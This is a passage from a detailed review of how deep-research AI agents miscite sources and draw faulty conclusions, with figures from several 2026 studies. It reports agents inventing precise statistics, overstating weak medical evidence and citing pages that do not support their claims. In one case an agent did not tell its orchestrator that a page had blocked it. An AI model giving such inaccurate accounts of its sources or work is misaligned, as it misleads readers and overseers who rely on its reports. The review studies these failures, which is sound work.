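Passages from different documents can support a sentence jointly, so the method doesn't penalise sound synthesis as DeepHalluBench can.

Suppose the Port Ellery researcher wrote one note on the 30 percent fall in diesel traffic, citing the transport report, and another on the 18 percent fall in admissions, citing the hospital bulletin. The orchestrator puts both figures in one sentence but cites only the transport report. Together the notes entail the sentence, and both have citations, so it passes the first three steps. In step 5, the judge drops the note about admissions because the sentence doesn't cite the bulletin. The remaining note supports only half the sentence, so the error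 is insufficient citations.

If the orchestrator had written that the zone reduced admissions by cutting traffic, step 2 should have caught the error, but the judge's instructions may let it through. They exempt conclusions and inferences drawn from earlier parts of the text from needing a citation, so the judge may discard the sentence before testing it. They also count a sentence as fully supported when "most information" in it is supported, so the judge may overlook one unjustified causal word. The study therefore probably undercounts logical hallucinations.

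For each snippet, the judge only checks whether the original page supports all of it, because a passage can be misleading without the surrounding text.

### The four error types in practice

The appendix to the study has examples of all four error types from AI-Q's orchestrator:

- Hallucination: a report cited a Japanese study of what consumers would pay for food safety as a reason to expect spending per unit of food to rise. Two parts of the sentence had no support in the orchestrator's input.
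- Uncited input reliance: a report explained how a model's attention patterns can show which data it focuses on. The explanation came from a passage in a researcher's note that had no citation.
- Uncited output: a researcher's note quoted Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 shareholder letter on keeping major holdings whatever their price, with a link. The orchestrator paraphrased the quotation and dropped the link.
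- Insufficient citations: a report gave the average duration of two kinds of central bank reserves as about 10 and 27 months. The researcher had cited one World Bank document for these figures, and the orchestrator cited another.

The reserves example is what earlier sections call a misattribution. The Japanese example is harder to classify because the cited page discusses some of the points missing from the orchestrator's input, and Hirsch and colleagues suspect that these points were already part of the model's knowledge. In this study, then, a claim is a hallucination if the component's input did not support it, even if the cited page does.

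### How often each component made mistakes

Hirsch and colleagues ran the systems on 20 questions from DeepResearch Bench. For each question, they sampled up to ten sentences from each component, or whole snippets if the component extracts snippets.

| System | Component | Model or service | Samples | With errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI-Q | Searcher, snippets from one page | Tavily | 189 | 3.8% |
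| AI-Q | Searcher, answers covering several pages | Tavily | 192 | 62.0% |
| AI-Q | Planner | GPT-5.2 | 121 | 22.0% |
| AI-Q | Researcher | Nemotron Nano 30B | 200 | 70.8% |
| AI-Q | Orchestrator | GPT-5.2 | 193 | 30.9% |
| MS-Agent | Searcher, snippets from one page | GPT-5 nano | 110 | 6.4% |
| MS-Agent | Searcher, summaries of one page | GPT-5 nano | 110 | 0.9% |
| MS-Agent | Researcher | GPT-5 mini | 170 | 46.6% |
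| MS-Agent | Reporter | GPT-5 mini | 190 | 61.6% |
| MS-Agent | Orchestrator | GPT-5 | 183 | 16.8% |
| TrajectoryKit | Searcher, digests of one page | gpt-oss-20b | 154 | 14.9% |
| TrajectoryKit | Researcher | gpt-oss-20b | 200 | 50.0% |
| TrajectoryKit | Orchestrator | gpt-oss-20b | 176 | 92.5% |

Searchers that handled one page at a time made errors in 0.9 to 14.9 percent of samples. Every other component made errors more often, including AI-Q's planner, even though missing citations don't count as errors for the planner.

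Summarizing one page has an advantage because the test automatically counts that page as the summary's citation, so the citation can't be lost. But the test treats the sources of AI-Q's search answers the same way, and 62.0 percent of the sampled sentences from those answers still had errors. Combining several pages therefore seems to be harder in itself. MS-Agent's results also suggest that the task matters, since its smallest model, GPT-5 nano, had the lowest error rates when it worked from single pages.

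The components also differed in how many of their mistakes were hallucinations. In AI-Q, hallucinations made up 79 percent of the researcher's mistakes and 31 percent of the orchestrator's. Given the error rates in the table, this means that about 56 percent of the researcher's sampled sentences were hallucinations, compared with about 10 percent of the orchestrator's. In MS-Agent, hallucinations made up 92 percent of the researcher's mistakes, 78 percent of the reporter's and none of the orchestrator's.

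### Following an error back to its source

Many of these mistakes never reach the reader, because the orchestrator doesn't use everything it receives. To trace the errors that do, Hirsch and colleagues start with the finished report. They compare each sentence that needs a citation with the pages it cites, ignoring any link that the system never retrieved. If the pages don't support the sentence, the researchers run the five-step check on the orchestrator. If the orchestrator made a mistake, they attribute the error to it and stop. Otherwise, they run the same check on each component that wrote a passage the sentence relied on. They keep working backward until they find a mistake or reach an original web page.

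One AI-Q report said that the US Space Force planned to add tracking data for objects near the Moon to shared databases. The orchestrator accurately summarised the researcher's note, which accurately restated Tavily's written answer, but none of that answer's source pages mentioned the plan. The researcher cited real news articles for the claim, and the orchestrator kept those links.

Rewriting can also make a made-up claim harder to notice. In another run, the researcher invented a procedure for resizing a Google computing cluster on a schedule, including commands that do not appear in the official documentation it cited. The orchestrator reduced this to a vague remark about scheduled limits. The remark was faithful to the researcher's note, but it left out the invented commands, so readers had much less reason to be suspicious.

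The next table gives the results for the finished reports.

| System | Citation recall | Where the errors began | Errors that were hallucinations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI-Q | 58.7% | Orchestrator 84.7%, researcher 14.8%, searcher 0.4% | About 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | Orchestrator 52.6%, reporter 47.4% | About 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | Orchestrator 100% | 95% |

Some of MS-Agent's errors are formatting errors. Its reports sometimes cite the system's internal notes, with labels such as "Note: 02e74b", instead of web pages. Hirsch and colleagues ignore these citations because a reader can't follow them, even if the note lists a good source.

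TrajectoryKit has a more serious problem, because its orchestrator repeatedly attributed precise, invented statistics to its sources. Its reports were still competitive with MS-Agent's on RACE, the benchmark's measure of report quality, so a system can get a respectable quality score despite very poor citations.

### Why AI-Q's orchestrator gets most of the blame

AI-Q's orchestrator made mistakes in 30.9 percent of its sentences, less than half the researcher's rate, but caused 84.7 percent of the errors in the final reports. The first figure is a share of the orchestrator's sentences, while the second is a share of the errors in the final reports. Suppose a report has 100 sentences and the orchestrator introduces errors into 31 of them. If other components introduce six more errors, the orchestrator caused 31 of the 37 errors, or 84 percent.

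Surprisingly few errors come from the researcher, given that 70.8 percent of its sampled sentences contained an error. If each report sentence relied on one randomly chosen sentence from the notes, only about 20 percent would be free of errors from either component (69.1 percent of 29.2 percent), but actual citation recall was 58.7 percent. The orchestrator may be choosing the better parts of the notes. Some of the researcher's mistakes may also not count as errors in the final check, which uses full pages, because a claim that goes beyond the text the researcher received can still have support elsewhere on the cited page.

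The search also starts with the orchestrator and stops at the first mistake it finds, so it can miss mistakes that other components made earlier. If the researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the search attributes the error only to the orchestrator. Correcting the orchestrator would leave the invented claim in the report, now with a citation. The 84.7 percent is therefore not an estimate of how many errors a perfect orchestrator would remove.

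### Two simple repairs

NVIDIA says AI-Q uses a program to compare every link in the report with the list of retrieved sources and remove links that don't match. The program doesn't test whether a source supports the sentence that cites it. If it removes a link but the sentence stays, the claim is left uncited.

Hirsch and colleagues tried two changes to AI-Q separately. The first replaced the researcher's notes with raw snippets from the pages the notes cited. AI-Q normally appends these snippets to the notes, so in practice the change only deleted the researcher's own writing. The second added a sentence to the orchestrator's instructions: "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations."

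They tested both on all 50 English questions in DeepResearch Bench. The figures after ± are standard errors, which measure how much an average might vary by chance.

| Version of AI-Q | Report quality (RACE) | Citation recall | Citation precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 52.6 ± 0.4 | 64.5 ± 3.9 | 87.6 ± 3.0 |
| Snippets in place of notes | 52.4 ± 0.7 | 69.7 ± 4.1 | 94.1 ± 2.0 |
| Citation instruction | 52.6 ± 0.6 | 69.6 ± 3.2 | 91.0 ± 2.3 |

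Recall was about five percentage points higher with either change, and report quality was almost the same. Hirsch and colleagues call the improvement substantial, but the standard errors are too large to be sure that recall improved at all. If the results for each version were independent, the difference in recall between the original and the snippet version would have a standard error of about 5.7 points, which is larger than the difference. Every version answered the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison could be more precise, but the published figures don't include one. The best-supported gain is in precision, which rose 6.5 points with snippets, with a standard error of about 3.6 on the same assumption.

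The snippet repair is still appealing because it removes the output of AI-Q's least reliable component and hardly changes quality scores. It also fits Liu's finding that a summary works better when its writer can see the original record.

With the citation instruction, uncited sentences fell from 48 to 13 percent of the orchestrator's errors, but other citation errors rose from 22 to 47 percent, so citation errors overall fell only from 70 to 60 percent. The orchestrator may have added links to sentences it would otherwise have left uncited, without citing everything those sentences relied on. The researcher's share of final errors also rose, from 14.8 to 23.0 percent, as one would expect if the orchestrator's mistakes had masked some of the researcher's.

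Neither repair has the orchestrator check whether a conclusion follows from its evidence. With the citation instruction, hallucinations' share of the orchestrator's remaining errors rose from 30 to 40 percent, though the number of hallucinations may not have increased. A more thorough repair would rebuild the report writer around checked claims.

### Model strength or architecture

Hirsch and colleagues think the strength of the underlying model explains which kinds of error dominate. In AI-Q and MS-Agent, the orchestrators run on stronger models than the researchers and hallucinate less. TrajectoryKit uses the same small model throughout, and hallucinations account for most errors at every stage.

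This is plausible, but the systems differ in other ways. TrajectoryKit's researchers don't number their citations, which could make it harder for any orchestrator to match claims to sources. The small model's error rate also varied by role, from 14.9 percent on single-page digests to 50.0 percent as researcher and 92.5 percent as orchestrator. Model strength can't explain this variation, because the model was the same. Hirsch and colleagues acknowledge that a proper test would run one system with the same model in every role, and leave this to future work.

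*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled comparison on a simpler task, in which four models were asked for facts such as books' publication years and countries' growth rates. In one setup, a single agent did all the searching. In another, an orchestrator had to give each item to a separate copy of the same model and saw only that copy's final answer. Both setups averaged 77 percent accuracy on facts from before the models' training data ended. On newer facts, the single agent averaged 75 percent and the delegating system 66 percent.

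Some information was lost in each direction between the orchestrator and the search agent. One orchestrator assumed that a new book, *The Calamity Club*, was a film, and asked for the film's release year. In another case, a World Bank page blocked the search agent. The agent didn't report this, so the orchestrator kept making requests that failed in the same way. Instructing agents to report such failures helped only a little. Handing work over can therefore reduce accuracy even when both sides use the same model, although these tasks were single-fact lookups, which are much easier than writing a cited report.

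The diagnosis used only 20 questions, and sentences from the same report are likely to share problems, so its 200 sentences provide less information than 200 independent samples would. Human annotators checked the judge only on AI-Q, where they agreed with it 76 percent of the time. The judge and the annotators agreed 75 percent of the time about which passages supported a sentence, and a wrong choice of passage can lead the tracing method to the wrong component. If the judge wrongly fails the orchestrator, the tracing stops there, which inflates the orchestrator's share of the errors.

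Other automatic methods are also unreliable at locating errors. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* introduces DRIFT, which lists the few claims that shape an agent's later work and checks whether the trajectory supports them. According to its project page, *Span-level error localization for deep-research agents* (2026), DRIFT scored 48 to 55 out of 100 with four models, on a measure that rewards finding errors and penalises false alarms. The same models scored 22 to 34 without DRIFT, when they read the whole trajectory and marked the errors.

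AI-Q's design has also changed. The 84.7 percent figure applies to the older design, in which the orchestrator wrote the report itself. A later version of NVIDIA's *Deep Researcher Agent* describes a separate writer that normally produces the final report from the plan, research notes and captured sources, while the orchestrator only coordinates the work.

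## Wrong conclusions from the right evidence

One way to separate errors of inference from errors of searching is to give a model all the evidence it needs and see whether it still gets the answer wrong. Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026) did this with chemistry questions in *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*. Even with all the evidence, the models got nearly a third of the answers wrong, and they did better when they found the evidence themselves over several searches. Most of that improvement seems to come from reasoning in steps, and little from the searching itself.

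### Three ways of answering the same questions

The questions are "multi-hop", which means that answering one takes a chain of facts, and each link (or hop) is in a different document. The dataset has 1,186 of them, with one to four hops each and short answers such as the name of a class of compounds. Eleven models answered them under three conditions:

- No context: the model relies on its memory.
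- Gold context: the model receives the exact paragraphs behind the question, all at once. They average about 190 tokens (words or pieces of words) each, so even a four-hop question comes with only about 750 tokens of evidence, none of it irrelevant.
- Iterative RAG: the model searches a collection of chemistry texts up to five times.

In the iterative condition, each search returns ten passages. The model writes a partial answer recording what it has established, then either searches for the next missing fact or gives its final answer. Its context holds all ten new passages but at most two from each earlier search, so never more than 18 in total. This is a small version of a deep-research agent's loop, with a short answer at the end instead of a report.

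Average accuracy was 37.2 percent with no context, 69.1 percent with gold context and 80.9 percent with iterative RAG. All eleven models did best with iterative RAG. GPT-4o improved the most over its gold-context score, from 56.3 to 82.0 percent, and Mistral Large improved the least, from 72.6 to 75.3 percent.

Searching also caused some losses that the averages don't show. Mistral Large answered 13.8 percent of the whole set correctly only when it searched, but searching also made it miss about 11 percent that it had got right with gold context. On average, models that searched gave wrong answers to 6.7 percent of the questions that they had answered correctly from memory, with no context.

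### Why several searches beat complete evidence

Astaraki and colleagues think searching helps because the model can work on one step of the reasoning at a time. Once its partial answer names a compound, for example, it can search for that compound next. A model that receives all the facts at once has to work out how they connect and combine them in one go.

But some models did not write out their reasoning in the gold-context condition. GPT-4o wrote an average of 10 tokens, just the answer, compared with 449 when it searched. Astaraki and colleagues therefore retested three models with the same gold paragraphs and an instruction to reason step by step.

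| Model | Gold context | Gold context with step-by-step reasoning | Iterative RAG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 78.1% | 82.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, standard | 68.1% | 81.5% | 84.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 73.3% | 83.2% | 86.1% |

Reasoning over the same paragraphs closed about four fifths of the gap for each model. The remaining three or four points are the best evidence that searching in stages itself helps. Output length can't fully explain them, because the standard version of Claude wrote more when reasoning over the gold paragraphs (910 tokens) than when searching (715) but scored lower.

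Another possible explanation is that some of the passages a searching model receives state a needed fact more plainly than the gold paragraph does. The gold paragraphs are the minimum needed to answer the question, while a searching model receives ten or more passages of up to 220 words each. Giving models the gold paragraphs one at a time would distinguish between the two explanations.

Astaraki and colleagues also suggest that complete evidence overloads the model. That seems unlikely with 750 tokens of evidence, and their check gives it little support. The gold paragraphs were about the same length for questions that models could answer only after searching and for questions they answered without searching.

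### Composition failure

The searching models still got about one question in five wrong. Astaraki and colleagues had a language model audit the logs for questions that each model couldn't answer from memory. They call an error a composition failure if the right answer appears in the retrieved text but the final answer names something else, is too vague to name it, or merges several things. On average, 87.3 percent of the wrong answers were composition failures.

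GPT-5 had the lowest rate, at 71.8 percent, but this doesn't mean it reasoned best. It retrieved nothing on at least one hop in 29 percent of questions, the worst result of the eleven, so more of its errors came from missing evidence.

A stricter count, which includes only composition failures where the retrieved text covered every hop, averages 58.6 percent. The wording leaves it unclear whether this is a share of all wrong answers or only of those with full coverage, but the other published figures settle the question. Models missed a hop in about 16 percent of questions and answered 49.2 percent of those correctly, compared with 77.9 percent of the rest. That makes about 8 wrong answers with a missing hop and 19 with full coverage per 100 questions.

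The 58.6 percent must be a share of all wrong answers. If it were a share of only the 19, it would represent 11 composition failures. Even if the other 8 were all composition failures, the total would be 19 out of 27, or about 70 percent, not the reported 87.3. It follows that when coverage was complete, more than four in five wrong answers were composition failures.

However, the audit counts a hop as covered if any retrieved passage mentions its main entity or relationship, but a passage can name a compound without stating the fact the question depends on. In some of the cases labeled "full coverage", the model may therefore not have had the evidence.

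Conversely, a model can reach the right answer from incomplete evidence. In one case the model correctly answered "a coordination polymer" although nothing it had retrieved described the molecule that connects the first fact to the last. It apparently supplied that link from memory. The answer counts as a success in the accuracy score, even though the retrieved evidence doesn't entail it.

### A failed question, step by step

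One question asks which class of ligands, "alongside compounds known for forming Weitz type redox derivatives", affects how well certain catalysts work. (Ligands are molecules or ions that attach to a metal atom.) The reasoning goes like this:

1. The compounds that form Weitz-type derivatives are organophosphorus compounds, a group that includes phosphines.
2. One retrieved passage names two kinds of ligand that influence the catalysts: organophosphorus compounds and N-heterocyclic carbenes.
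3. The question asks for the class that acts *alongside* the organophosphorus compounds, so the answer is N-heterocyclic carbenes.

The model retrieved the crucial passage in its first search. It then searched for phosphines and another family of compounds, filled its context with text about phosphine catalysts, and answered "phosphine ligands". That answer was wrong because the question had already used phosphines as its point of reference. The facts the model relied on may still all have been correct, since phosphines do affect catalysts.

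Astaraki and colleagues call this a distractor latch, in which successive searches settle on a related but wrong subject. Accuracy was 30.9 percent in runs with a latch and 84.8 percent in runs without one. (Harder questions probably produce more latches, so the latch itself may not account for the whole difference.)

Other composition failures are much milder. For one question about a field of study, the expected answer was "uranium chemistry". The model had retrieved a sentence with that phrase and another that mentioned "actinide chemists", and it answered "actinide chemistry". Uranium is an actinide, so the answer is imprecise but hardly a false conclusion. The composition failure rate is therefore an upper limit on the rate of logical hallucination.

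### Counts from longer tasks

Chemistry questions with one-line answers are very different from research reports. *A Benchmark for Deep Information Synthesis* (Paul, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) presents DEEPSYNTH, a set of 120 tasks that require analysing data from official sources. One task is to find which South-East Asian countries' exports of telecommunications and computer services were negatively correlated with the region's GDP.

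Two annotators examined 32 tasks that OWL, an open-source agent running GPT-4.1, had failed. The agent had accessed the right information but drawn the wrong conclusion in 16 of them, and had failed to find or open the right source in 15. A task could be counted in both groups. The wrong conclusions included misreadings and mistakes in multi-step analysis as well as faulty logic.

Better plans help a lot, but scores stay low. When Paul and colleagues gave another search agent the correct list of steps for each task, but not the intermediate answers, its score rose from 3.8 to 10.5 out of 100.

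They also report that a failed step led to another failed step at least 91 percent of the time, and conclude that early errors cascade. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly every later step failed anyway, and the figure would be close to 100 percent even if the steps had no effect on one another. The models also scored higher on the final answers than on any intermediate step, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they couldn't recover from early errors.

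Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) set a task closer to real research in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* Their benchmark, SciConBench, uses medical questions that have been answered by Cochrane reviews, in which experts collect the studies on a question, judge their quality and write a conclusion. An agent has to write its own concluding paragraph from material on the web, while a filter blocks the review itself.

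Jung and colleagues score the paragraph's atomic claims against the review. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines accuracy and completeness. OpenAI's o3-deep-research scored highest in the original test, at 0.337. Without the filter it scored 0.508, so some of that higher score came from finding the finished answer. In September 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol reached 0.411 on a newer set of reviews. The reviewers' own conclusions score 0.95, so the scoring method explains little of the shortfall.

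To find out where agents went wrong, Jung and colleagues read 20 randomly chosen logs. They found failures of synthesis in 18 and failures of retrieval or source selection in 6. Besides the errors they had already found in finished conclusions, two kinds of synthesis failure stood out:

- Overstated certainty: agents turned "insufficient" or "very uncertain" evidence into claims that a treatment works, even when they had retrieved the Cochrane review.
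- Fabricated statistics: agents gave precise effect sizes that appeared in none of their sources.

Only the first is a logical hallucination, and there are no separate counts for the two, so 18 out of 20 can't be taken as the rate of bad inferences.

In one example from a separate sample of 30 conclusions, Gemini 3 Pro wrote that "high-quality evidence" shows that the DASH diet prevents cardiovascular disease. According to the Cochrane review, the diet's effect on major cardiovascular outcomes is inconclusive, and the certainty of the evidence is low to very low.

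In another case, o3-deep-research reported that early open surgery for bleeding in the brain did not significantly improve survival or recovery, whereas the review found that surgery to remove the clot may improve both. Jung and colleagues classify this as an error in the direction of the effect. But the agent's sentence is about open surgery, while the review's conclusion is about clot removal in general. The agent may have described its trials accurately and then used them to answer a broader question.

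Yu and colleagues counted errors in full-length reports, 100 from each of two agents. They found "synthesis hallucination" in 25 reports from Open Deep Research, which ran on GPT-5, and in 80 from Step Deep Research, which ran on Step-3.5-Flash. Because they use the term mostly for fabrication, these figures are weak evidence of how often the agents made faulty inferences. GPT-5 also judged the reports, and may have undercounted errors in those it had written.

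Another of their categories, closer to logical hallucination, covers agents that ignore conflicts between sources or rely too heavily on the ones they found first. This happened in 10 of Open Deep Research's reports and 23 of Step Deep Research's. Yu and colleagues warn that Step Deep Research tends to combine this error with synthesis hallucination. It did so in 18 of the 23 reports, but 80 percent of all its reports contained synthesis hallucination, so about 18 would be expected by chance. The overlap is more striking for Open Deep Research, where 9 of the 10 reports with this error also contained synthesis hallucination, compared with only a quarter of all its reports.

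These studies count different things, and none gives a rate for logical hallucination alone. In all of them, though, finding the right source often wasn't enough to reach the right conclusion.

### Recurring faulty inferences

Before planting errors in their test claims, Huang and colleagues studied the mistakes in real deep-research reports and grouped them by stage. Collection errors involve bad sources, while analysis and generalisation errors are mostly faulty inferences. The table uses the invented Port Ellery report to illustrate some of these errors and three from the other studies.

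| Faulty inference | Port Ellery example | Described by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reversing cause and effect | The council opened the zone because admissions were falling. | Huang and colleagues |
| Merging separate facts | Diesel traffic and asthma admissions both fell by 30 percent. | Huang and colleagues |
| Overgeneralising | Low-emission zones reduce childhood asthma. | Huang and colleagues |
| Dropping a qualifier | Admissions fell by 18 percent, when the source calls the figure provisional. | Huang and colleagues |
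| Overstating certainty | Strong evidence links the zone to better health, when the only evidence is two trends. | Jung and colleagues |
| Selecting evidence | The zone worked, according to ten articles, when an eleventh found the same fall elsewhere. | Yu and colleagues |
| Assuming a missing link | Less diesel traffic meant cleaner air, so admissions fell, when no source measured the air. | Astaraki and colleagues |

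The original Port Ellery error, which infers a cause from two trends over the same period, can combine several of these errors. It rests on an assumption that the air became cleaner, leaves out what happened in other cities and lacks a qualifier. Each kind of error needs a different repair. A dropped qualifier can be restored, but a missing link requires another search or a weaker conclusion.

### How well experts and models catch the errors

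The specialists who checked claims for Huang and colleagues correctly judged 60.8 percent of the 143 claims with known labels. Calling every claim unsupported would have scored 84 percent, because 120 of the claims contained a planted error. The specialists got 56 claims wrong, and only 23 claims were sound, so they must have accepted at least 33 of the planted errors.

A second opinion from a checking agent helped when the agent was right. In the first round of review, the agent had the correct answer for 40 of the 56 claims that the specialists had misjudged, and the specialists corrected 32 of those 40. They corrected none of the 16 that the agent also got wrong. The agent was also wrong about 23 claims that the specialists had judged correctly, and they switched to the wrong answer on 4 of those.

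Huang and colleagues tested four conventional fact-checkers, most of which compare claims with short search snippets, and found that the checkers' accuracy ranged from 52.5 to 58.5 percent. Roughly 60 percent of the test claims were supported, so a program that always answered "supported" would have done at least as well.

GPT-Researcher, a deep-research agent adapted to check claims, reached 69.1 percent. It recognised almost every supported claim but, judging by its precision, also accepted about three quarters of the unsupported ones. Huang and colleagues explain that such agents tend to accept sources that are on the right topic but don't support the claim.

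Their own checker, DeepFact-Eval, searches for relevant documents and then runs detailed follow-up queries on each one. It reached 83.4 percent with GPT-4.1 and 87.2 percent with GPT-5. Judging by its precision and recall, the GPT-5 version detected about four fifths of the unsupported claims.

These scores probably overstate DeepFact-Eval's accuracy, because the specialists had revised the benchmark's labels after reading verdicts from the same two versions of the checker. Overall accuracy also doesn't show whether a checker catches faulty inferences as well as it catches invented references. I expect faulty inferences to be harder to catch, because even after finding every fact in the sources, a checker still has to notice that the conclusion doesn't follow.

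### Whether longer reasoning causes these errors

Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to go wrong, because each step can introduce a false premise for the next, but it also lets the model connect facts one at a time. In the chemistry experiment, the benefit outweighed the harm. Given the same paragraphs, models that reasoned step by step scored 10 to 22 points higher. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also scored 1.6 to 5.1 points higher with extended thinking than without it in all three original conditions.

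Accuracy tended to be lower on questions that took more searches. But models generally answered the easier questions early and carried the harder ones into later rounds, so the lower accuracy doesn't show that the extra searches did harm.

All these results are about final answers, but a chain of reasoning can reach the right answer through an unsupported step, as it did in the coordination polymer case. Longer reasoning could therefore improve accuracy while adding unsupported statements. Counting errors can also give a different result from measuring their rate. A model that makes 4 errors in 40 statements makes more errors than one that makes 2 in 10, but its error rate is half as high.

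An October 2026 survey of 312 works found no matched comparison that establishes a trade-off between longer reasoning and hallucination. A proper test would use the same model, questions and evidence, vary only the amount of reasoning, and check every intermediate claim as well as the answer.

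## Does more searching make reports less accurate?

Every extra search gives a deep-research agent more evidence, but also more text to keep track of when it writes the report. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) raised GPT-5.4's limit from 2 tool calls to 150, and the share of its cited claims that passed a fact check against the source fell from 79 to 17 percent. The decline is probably real, but it is much less clear that the extra searching caused it. Longer reports and the study's way of matching claims to sources could have produced the same result.

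### Turning a report into checkable claims

The agents in this study write in Markdown, a plain-text format that marks headings and links with punctuation. A parser, which is an ordinary program rather than a language model, converts each report into a tree of its parts and finds the citations, whether they are numbered references, footnotes or links in the text. It then splits the text into sentences and pairs each one with its citations. The parser also applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence earlier in that passage.

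Each pair of a claim and a source goes through three checks:

- Link works: a program tests whether the address returns readable content.
- Relevant content: a model judge decides whether the source is about the same topic as the claim. It sees only 5,000 characters of the source, or roughly 800 words.
- Fact check: a model judge decides whether the source supports the claim's facts, numbers and dates. The claim fails if the source contradicts it, doesn't mention it or leaves the judge uncertain.

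Like citation recall, the fact check can't distinguish logical hallucinations from fabrications, because both should fail it. Onweller and colleagues calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand, but they don't report how often they agreed with it.

The first comparison covered 14 models. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94 percent of links worked and at least 80 percent of sources were relevant, but the share of claims that passed the fact check ranged from 39 percent (GPT-5 Mini) to 77 percent (Claude Opus 4.5). The three open models produced a cited report for only 17 to 40 percent of questions.

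Onweller and colleagues give weak evidence for their claim that citing more reduces accuracy. OpenAI's models cited the most and Anthropic's had the highest scores, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored higher than three of the five Claude models.

### Raising the limit on tool calls

In the depth experiment, Onweller and colleagues ran two of the models with seven limits on tool calls. The table gives the share of claims that passed the fact check. The study doesn't report the number of claim–source pairs, so the table also gives the smallest number that could produce the published percentages.

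| Limit on tool calls | GPT-5.4: supported | GPT-5.4: smallest sample | Claude Opus 4.6: supported | Claude Opus 4.6: smallest sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 78.6% | 14 | 80.0% | 5 |
| 10 | 45.9% | 98 | 74.4% | 39 |
| 30 | 43.0% | 135 | 69.2% | 13 |
| 50 | 38.0% | 142 | 61.2% | 49 |
| 70 | 35.5% | 107 | 61.7% | 47 |
| 100 | 37.2% | 43 | 58.7% | 46 |
| 150 | 16.7% | 120 | 57.9% | 19 |

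The shares of working links and relevant sources stayed above 92 percent throughout. The share of supported claims fell by an average of about 42 percentage points (61.9 for GPT-5.4 and 22.1 for Claude), which the study gives as 42 percent. In relative terms, GPT-5.4 lost 79 percent of its initial score and Claude lost 28 percent.

The smallest samples are the minimum sizes that could produce the reported scores. A score of 80.0 percent requires at least five pairs, with four passing, and 78.6 percent requires at least 14, with 11 passing. The real samples could be several times larger, and the method assumes that each percentage is a simple share of the same set of pairs. But other figures suggest that the samples were small. The study describes a pool of 130 questions, yet every success rate in the 14-model comparison is a whole multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests that each model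 answered only 30. GPT-5.4 had 2,159 links checked in that comparison, or about 72 per question. At that rate, the smallest samples in the table would come from no more than about two reports per depth.

If Claude's starting score is four out of five, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 28 to 99 percent, so the size of Claude's fall is very weak evidence. The order of the results is better evidence. For each model, the scores fall at every step except one. If depth made no difference and the seven scores came in random order, they would follow a downward order this closely only about once in 720 tries. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the trend, though it could easily account for much of the starting score.

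### Whether too much material explains the fall

Onweller and colleagues conclude that too much information overwhelms the models. They point out that the agents kept finding working, relevant sources and got worse only at accurately stating what those sources contained.

The timing doesn't fit this explanation well. More than half of the drop in GPT-5.4's score came between 2 and 10 tool calls, when the agent had read fairly little. The score fell only about nine more points between 10 and 100 calls. In the chemistry experiment described earlier, models that searched up to five times gave better answers than models that received the evidence all at once. Something other than the amount of text may explain the early drop.

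The scores may have fallen because of how much source text the judge saw. The study mentions the cut to 5,000 characters only for the relevance check and doesn't give a limit for the fact check. If the same cut applied to both, a claim taken from page 12 of a transport report would fail the fact check even if it was accurate, while the report's opening would be enough to establish its topic. Huang and colleagues note that the support for a claim in a deep-research report is often spread across a document. An agent with more tool calls can open more long documents and draw on details deep inside them, so the cut could lower its fact-check scores while relevance stayed steady.

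The rule for uncited sentences could have the same effect. Suppose a Port Ellery paragraph has three uncited sentences about traffic and asthma, followed by one about the council's vote with a link to the council notice. The parser checks all four against the notice, and the three uncited ones fail. If deeper searches lead to longer paragraphs with fewer links, scores on this check will fall even if the agent gets every fact right. The relevance score would hardly change, because all four sentences are about the zone.

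The study also checks each source separately, so it can reject a sound sentence that combines information from two documents, as DeepHalluBench's claim check can. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) raises this objection to a similar citation score, and attributes most of an accuracy gap between two versions of its own agent to this problem. An agent that has found more sources can combine more of them in a sentence, so checking them separately could also lower scores as depth increases.

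Deeper searches probably also lead to longer reports with claims that are harder to get right, although Onweller and colleagues don't report length. Length alone seems to matter only a little. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), the accuracy of short biographies fell from 94.5 percent at 100 words to 90.5 percent at about 500. But an agent with two tool calls can do little more than search, open a page and repeat what is on it. With ten, it can also compare sources and explain their differences, which gives it many more ways to make mistakes.

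The smallest samples in the table fit this account. If these figures are right, and each depth used the same questions, GPT-5.4 went from 14 claim–source pairs at 2 calls to 98 at 10. Passing pairs rose from 11 to 45, while failing pairs rose from 3 to 53. The deeper reports would then contain about four times as many good citations as the shallow ones, but also far more bad ones. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) found a similar imbalance when agents revised their reports. After reflecting on its draft, one agent made notably more claims, but the number of supported claims did not keep pace.

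Two other gaps in the study are less likely to have created the trend. Using different questions at each depth would mostly add noise. The study also sets a maximum number of calls but doesn't report how many the agents made. Agents that stopped early would flatten the curve.

Overload could still be part of the answer. An experiment to isolate its effect would need to keep the questions and report length the same, give the writer 10, 50 or 150 documents that always include the necessary ones, and check every claim against the full text of all its sources together.

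### Other experiments on depth

Experiments that score final answers instead of citations find much smaller effects. On 100 questions from *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a benchmark of Korean web-browsing questions, raising the limit from 10 searches to 20 lowered one model's accuracy by 1 percent and raised another's by 4 percent. In *PaperMind* (2026), which tests questions about scientific papers, most of the improvement came from raising the limit from 4 tool calls to 6. Scores dipped slightly between 8 and 10, which the paper attributes to longer context diluting the relevant evidence. When Huang and colleagues increased GPT-Researcher's search depth for checking claims, its accuracy fell from 69.1 to 68.3 percent.

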